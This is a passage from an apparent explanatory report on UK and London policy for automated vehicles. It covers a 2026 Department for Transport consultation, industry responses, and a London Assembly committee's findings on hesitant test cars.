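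One respondent to an earlier Department for Transport call for evidence warned that an even higher standard could provoke aggressive driving if people found AVs too cautious. According to the department's summary, others wanted the authorities to check how AVs on the road affect other people's behavior. The government must report on the fleet's performance every year, and checking for these effects would supply some of the evidence that is missing for San Francisco. ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions and objective measures.

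The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that companies were testing cars in the city and hoped to start passenger services later in the year. The national government issues the permits, but TfL must consent. The committee had heard about hesitant cars and unexpected maneuvers. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to tell whether a car that was parking was in its way. Threats or fines would not have helped the test car, because nobody was taking advantage of it.
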